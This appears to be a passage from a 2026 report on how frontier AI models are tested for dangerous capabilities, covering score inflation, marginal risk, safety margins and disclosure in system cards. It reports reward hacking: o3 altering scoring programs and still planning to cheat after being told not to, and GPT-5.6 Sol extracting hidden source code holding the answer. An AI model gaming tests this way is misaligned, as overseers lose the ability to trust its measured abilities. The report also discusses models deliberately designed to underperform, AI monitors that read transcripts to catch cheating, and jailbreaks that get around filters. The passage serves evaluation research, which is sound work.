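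Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities support the third premise best. But even for that premise, every model that has passed the test was designed to underperform.

By these standards, fine-tuning can probably give a more reliable upper estimate of a model's ability to hack than of its ability to help with biological weapons. Break-ins are easier to check than laboratory plans, so training can reward success even when no expert could have shown the model how to achieve it. The estimate for hacking still isn't very reliable, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds during training.

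### Scores that are too high

These efforts to raise a score can also push it above the model's actual ability. Memorised answers, leaked solutions, lucky guesses and cheating all inflate scores.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should exclude a task for memorisation only if they have more specific evidence than a surprisingly high score. Such evidence includes long passages copied from a known solution, high marks despite poor reasoning, or a program that works the first time on a task that normally takes several rounds of correction. Evaluators should then recalculate the score from the remaining tasks.

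Luck is easiest to correct for in multiple-choice tests. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% implies it knows only 20% of the answers. On longer tasks, METR recommends looking for successes on tasks that should be far too hard, and for large swings between attempts at the same task. A model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts may be guessing, though an ambiguous question could also cause such swings.

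METR is stricter about removing successes than about repairing failures, because a company that wants a low score has an incentive to dismiss successes as spurious. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people find the task much easier than they did when METR first timed them.

Automatic scoring can overstate how useful an answer is in practice, even when the answer is correct. On 18 real software tasks, METR found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests or was poorly written. This matters more if the concern is AI that speeds up software research than if it is a break-in, since an attacker rarely cares how tidy the code is.

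Cheating has become the most serious of these problems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 altered scoring programs or found the stored answers instead of solving the task. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, cheating was over 43 times as common, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program, and on one task in that set it cheated in every run. On one task, o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts after METR added instructions not to.

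METR looked for cheating by checking unusually high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. In one comparison, the score check found three cheating runs and the AI monitor found four, with two runs in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 ÷ 2, or six, so both may have missed one case. The true number could easily be higher, because both methods would probably miss subtle cheating.

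### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model gains by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.4 depending on how cheating was treated. Seven months later, the factor for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

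| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three treatments make different assumptions about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 10. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 20%, which assumes it would have solved none of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding them gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, which assumes the model is as likely to cheat on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 40% is too high.

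Discarding runs also removed data where METR had the least, leaving several of the longest informative tasks with no results. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That was reasonable, but it means METR's own test did little to establish the model's limit.

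The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, because the evaluator can then measure the result instead of assuming it. This takes time, and the model may find another loophole. METR notes that the prompt and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator should record any change to them.

For some threat models, the cheating itself is evidence of danger. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. That is little evidence of whether it could have written the program, but intruders also find and extract protected information. An evaluator measuring software skill should count that run as a failure or repeat it, while one measuring hacking ability should record what the model broke into.

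## Turning the results into a risk decision

Success rates alone aren't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. Only a few teams may be able to reproduce a condition that raises success to 60%, while one that raises it to 16% may be available to anyone for free. The developer can also withhold some conditions but not others.

### From a score to a claim about risk

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for them. Expertise, money and equipment are rungs that the attacker may already have. AI can add only some of the missing rungs. For example, an attacker could learn how to enrich uranium from a model but would still have to get the centrifuges elsewhere.

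For each condition, the evaluator asks who could supply it, what it would cost them, and whether the developer can withhold it. In an invented example, a developer wants to sell access to a closed model through an API and is considering offering a fine-tuning service. The baseline system breaks into 4% of practice servers.

| Condition | Who could supply it | Cost per attempt | Can the developer withhold it? |
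|---|---|---|---|
| Public scaffold with a command line | Anyone with access to the programming interface | $15 | No, but it can filter requests to the model |
| The same scaffold, plus fine-tuning on network security | Criminal groups with suitable data | $40 | Yes, by not opening the service |
| Unrestricted retraining of stolen weights | A state-backed team | $5,000 | Only by keeping the weights secure |

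To find out what attackers could do without the model being tested, the evaluator runs the best existing open-weight model on the same 300 tasks. It solves 13% with the public scaffold and 14% when it is also fine-tuned. She assumes the state-backed team already succeeds 40% of the time with its own tools. The team would make 50 attempts a year with the stolen model but has a 10% chance of stealing it, so she counts an expected five attempts a year.

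| Condition | Success rate | Attempts a year | Break-ins with this model | Break-ins with existing tools | Added by this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scaffold | 16% | 3,000 | 480 | 390 | 90 |
| Scaffold and fine-tuning | 28% | 1,000 | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| Stolen weights | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Stolen weights have the largest effect on the success rate, the public scaffold leads to the most break-ins, and the fine-tuning service adds the most to what attackers could already do.

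The ranking depends on guesses about how often people would attack, which no capability test measures. With more than about 4,700 attempts a year, the public scaffold would add more break-ins than the fine-tuning service. The table also counts every break-in equally. If a break-in by the state-backed team did 140 times as much damage as one by a criminal group, stolen weights would matter as much as the fine-tuning service. A gap that large is possible if the target is a power grid, so the developer still has good reason to protect the weights.

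### From the table to a decision

Suppose the developer decided before the tests to accept at most 50 added break-ins a year. It can leave out the fine-tuning service, add filters that stop two-thirds of attacks, or do both.

| Decision | Added break-ins a year |
|---|---|
| Release with the service and without filters | 231 |
| Release without either | 111 |
| Release with both | 78 |
| Release without the service and with filters | 38 |

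Leaving out the service prevents 120 break-ins rather than 140, because the criminal groups would use the public scaffold instead and still do slightly better than with existing tools. Attackers stopped by the filters would likewise switch to the older open-weight model.

Only the last option meets the limit, and only on the best estimates. The 3-point gap between the two models with the public scaffold has a 95% interval from about −3 to 9 points. At the top of that range, the last option would add over 90 break-ins. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a 3-point gap would take about 2,200 independent tasks per arm, far more than she has. Improving the filters is more practical. If they stopped five attacks in six, the total would stay below 50 even at the top of the range. The developer could therefore keep the fine-tuning service closed and, until the filters are that good,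 sell the model only to customers it has vetted.

Developers already withhold access in similar ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Fable has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block tasks such as writing attack code, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Business customers outside the vetting programme can still use Mythos through a product that scans code for flaws, so an evaluator would need to test that product separately.

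### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, regardless of what other tools they have. In the example, it is 763 break-ins a year before any safeguards. The marginal risk is 231, because attackers would carry out the other 532 with existing tools.

The case for marginal risk is that it measures what the developer can change. Refusing to release the model would prevent at most 231 break-ins and also deprive defenders and other customers of it. CSIS recommends a marginal-risk approach and says the updated version of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* takes one.

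One argument for using absolute risk is that marginal risk is hard to measure. It is the difference between two uncertain estimates, so a small test can easily miss it. The baseline for marginal risk also rises with each release. Three companies could each excuse releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the other two, although together they could have kept all three models off the market.

Whether an existing model is a fair baseline for a new model's risk depends on whether anyone can still withdraw it. An openly released model is a reasonable baseline because people will keep their copies whatever the developer decides, but the developer's own previous model is a poor one because the developer could restrict that too.

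### When small increases add up

Suppose a company allows each release's success rate to be at most 5 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. If the first model scores 4% and each later one adds 4 points, every release stays within the limit, but the sixth successor scores 28%.

Anthropic's recent system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards) contain comparisons of this kind. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

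In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz fears that arguing from one model's safety to the next's will keep old safety arguments in use too long, "as each marginal change is written off". The biology results he quotes from Anthropic's November card show how fast changes can accumulate. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. He complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

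A fixed reference point solves part of this problem. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so small gains since then add up. Anthropic's CB-2 should work the same way, because it describes a level of ability rather than a gain over the last model. But a threshold only helps if it doesn't change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic narrowed CB-2, which had covered significant help to attackers in general, so that a model must now replace the scarce expertise of leading specialists, which is harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but it should apply both the old and new thresholds to at least one model so readers can see whether the change affected the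 verdict.

### The safety margin

People will keep finding better scaffolds, prompts and training methods after the test. A safety margin allows for this by setting a limit below the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and a margin of 7 percentage points, the developer would act at 13%.

A developer can choose the margin by forecasting the gain from post-training enhancements. Suppose a model scores 12%, and earlier models in its family gained 6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement equivalent to five times the compute would add about 4 points (6 × log₁₀ 5), bringing the score to about 16%. A second enhancement of the same size would bring it to 20.4% if their effects multiply fully, but it might add almost nothing if they overlap. The developer therefore can't determine from this forecast whether the model will stay below 20%.

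Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, ran into this problem when they extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues. They wanted to know how fast enhancements improve over time, and therefore how much more dangerous a published or stolen model might become. They called their estimates very rough and warned that much of the work was guesswork. They concluded that there was not enough data, and called for experiments on how enhancements combine and how they directly affect performance on dangerous tasks.

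The forecasts also assume smooth gains, but changing only the harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points at the same reasoning setting. Retesting an old model on the same proxy tasks for dangerous capabilities is more direct. If last year's model scored 12% at release and now scores 19% with the best public scaffold, better scaffolding added 7 points in a year. This figure comes from only one model, and newer models may gain more, but it is based on the relevant tasks.

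The margin should also cover the time the developer needs to respond. For a closed model, that may be the few months until the next test. If the model's weights are public, as with gpt-oss, the margin has to cover every method people may invent while they still have copies.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also takes forecasts into account. It applies if the company would "observe or expect" AI to speed up its research progress by a specified degree, which Mowshowitz gives as a doubling. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, the model did not have this effect. Mowshowitz cites a central estimate of 1.88 for the speed-up inside Anthropic, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that this can't rule out a doubling. The estimate is for a newer internal model, which he considers close in ability to Mythos 5.2. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors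 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Companies also use the term "safety margin" for filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The wider margin makes filters block more borderline requests, including some from legitimate users, but it doesn't change what the model could do without the filters.

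### What should trigger a new test

The developer should decide before release which changes will reopen the question. Most of them leave the model itself untouched.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool in the product | Ordinary customers get an ability that only skilled users could add before | The product with the tool |
| A better public scaffold | Anyone with the programming interface can use it | The development tasks first, then the full test if scores rise |
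| Cheaper compute | The same money buys more or longer attempts | Success at the new affordable budget |
| A fine-tuning service | Customers can remove refusals or add skill | Fine-tuned copies with the provider's controls on |
| A leak of weights | Filters, data screening and account bans no longer work | Unrestricted retraining, with any tools |

A price cut can matter more than it seems. If the new model's cost per attempt in the example falls by 60%, the same money buys 7,500 attempts with the public scaffold instead of 3,000, and these would produce 1,200 break-ins. If the older model's price stayed the same, attackers using it would manage 390, so the new model would add 810 break-ins before filtering rather than 90. This assumes that money, rather than time or the fear of arrest, limited the attackers.

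After a leak, the developer could no longer rely on its filters or on blocking access to fine-tuning. If someone hosted the leaked model for other attackers, the added break-ins would rise from 38 to about 240. Testing after the leak would be too late to prevent the damage, so the evaluator should run the retraining arm before release.

New products can raise the same questions without a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 29 September, the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed a new appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent can work for far longer than one started for a single job, so an evaluator would want to check whether the original tests ran long enough.

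### What a report must state

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for detailed reports with a formula. It defines a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffold (including prompts and tools) and C the context, such as the users and the level of oversight. A test of M can't establish B unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant. In an experiment with three models, a prompt designed to help users check answers raised one model's score for supporting such checks to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. The paper studies alignment rather than misuse, but the formula applies equally well to a break-in.

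A reader who wants to judge a dangerous-capability result needs at least the following:

- the actor, the harm and the threshold, with the date on which the developer set the threshold
- the full set-up of each arm, including the model version, prompt, tools, token and time budgets, and safeguards
- the numbers of attempts, successes, refusals and interrupted runs, and the treatment of cheating
- the existing tools used to estimate marginal risk, and what limits the attacker even with the model's help
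- the conditions that nobody tested, and the reason
- the safety margin, the evidence for it and the changes that would trigger a new test
- who ran the tests, for how long, and who could edit the results

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that results should be reported both with and without safeguards. The difference between the two shows what the safeguards achieve.

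Small errors in describing a test's set-up can mislead readers badly. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Any estimate of an attacker's costs based on the original figure could have been far too low.

METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 test is a good example of how to state a test's limits. METR (2026) says that it had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks to test the model's ability to do AI research. It says that it did not try to verify whether the model met any specific Anthropic threshold, and it discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

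### How the 2026 system cards compare

Developers' published tests had large gaps in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4 in early 2024, so the comparison presumably covered only newer models. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and found limited evidence that it was doing so. OpenAI clearly did such testing on gpt-oss that August, though gpt-oss is a model with public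 weights.

The main documents from autumn 2026 are OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. They are much longer than most earlier ones, but comparing the companies condition by condition is still hard.

OpenAI's card, like *Path to Astra*, bases the Critical rating for cybersecurity on what Astra can do with tools. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in its coding product and with control of a computer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Each is only about a page long in a 217-page report, which leaves little room to describe scaffolds in enough detail for others to rebuild them.

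OpenAI reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks as the attacker makes more attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt, which is the right measure for an attacker who needs only one success. But this test measures how well the model refuses, so it can't replace a curve of break-in success against tokens used. Anthropic gave its expert teams 16 hours for each biology or chemistry task with Mythos 5.2, a budget that readers can at least compare with the time a real attacker would have.

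**Helpful-only versions.** Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's jailbreak tests switched off the filters used in its products but left the model's own refusals in place, because OpenAI wanted to measure those refusals. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym "without guardrails". This could mean that the filters were off or that the model's refusals had been removed, and the two setups can give very different scores.

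**Task-specific fine-tuning** remains the least visible condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, which lists the seven most important facts about the launch's safety, doesn't mention it. The paragraph on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 card doesn't either, and no heading in the misuse chapters of Google's report refers to it. The companies may have done such tests and described them elsewhere. But fine-tuning is one of the better ways to uncover a hidden ability, so a developer that used it would have good reason to include the result in its summary.

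Of the human trials, Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 gives the most detail. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. In the other, on rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. These are opinions about what would have happened, and people may overestimate how much a tool helped them. A control group without the model would have let Anthropic measure the uplift.

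A report can be long and still be hard to judge. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz praises Google for publishing so much, but he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also found that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. A developer could avoid the suspicion that it picked favorable comparisons by choosing its comparison models before testing and reporting every measure for each of them.
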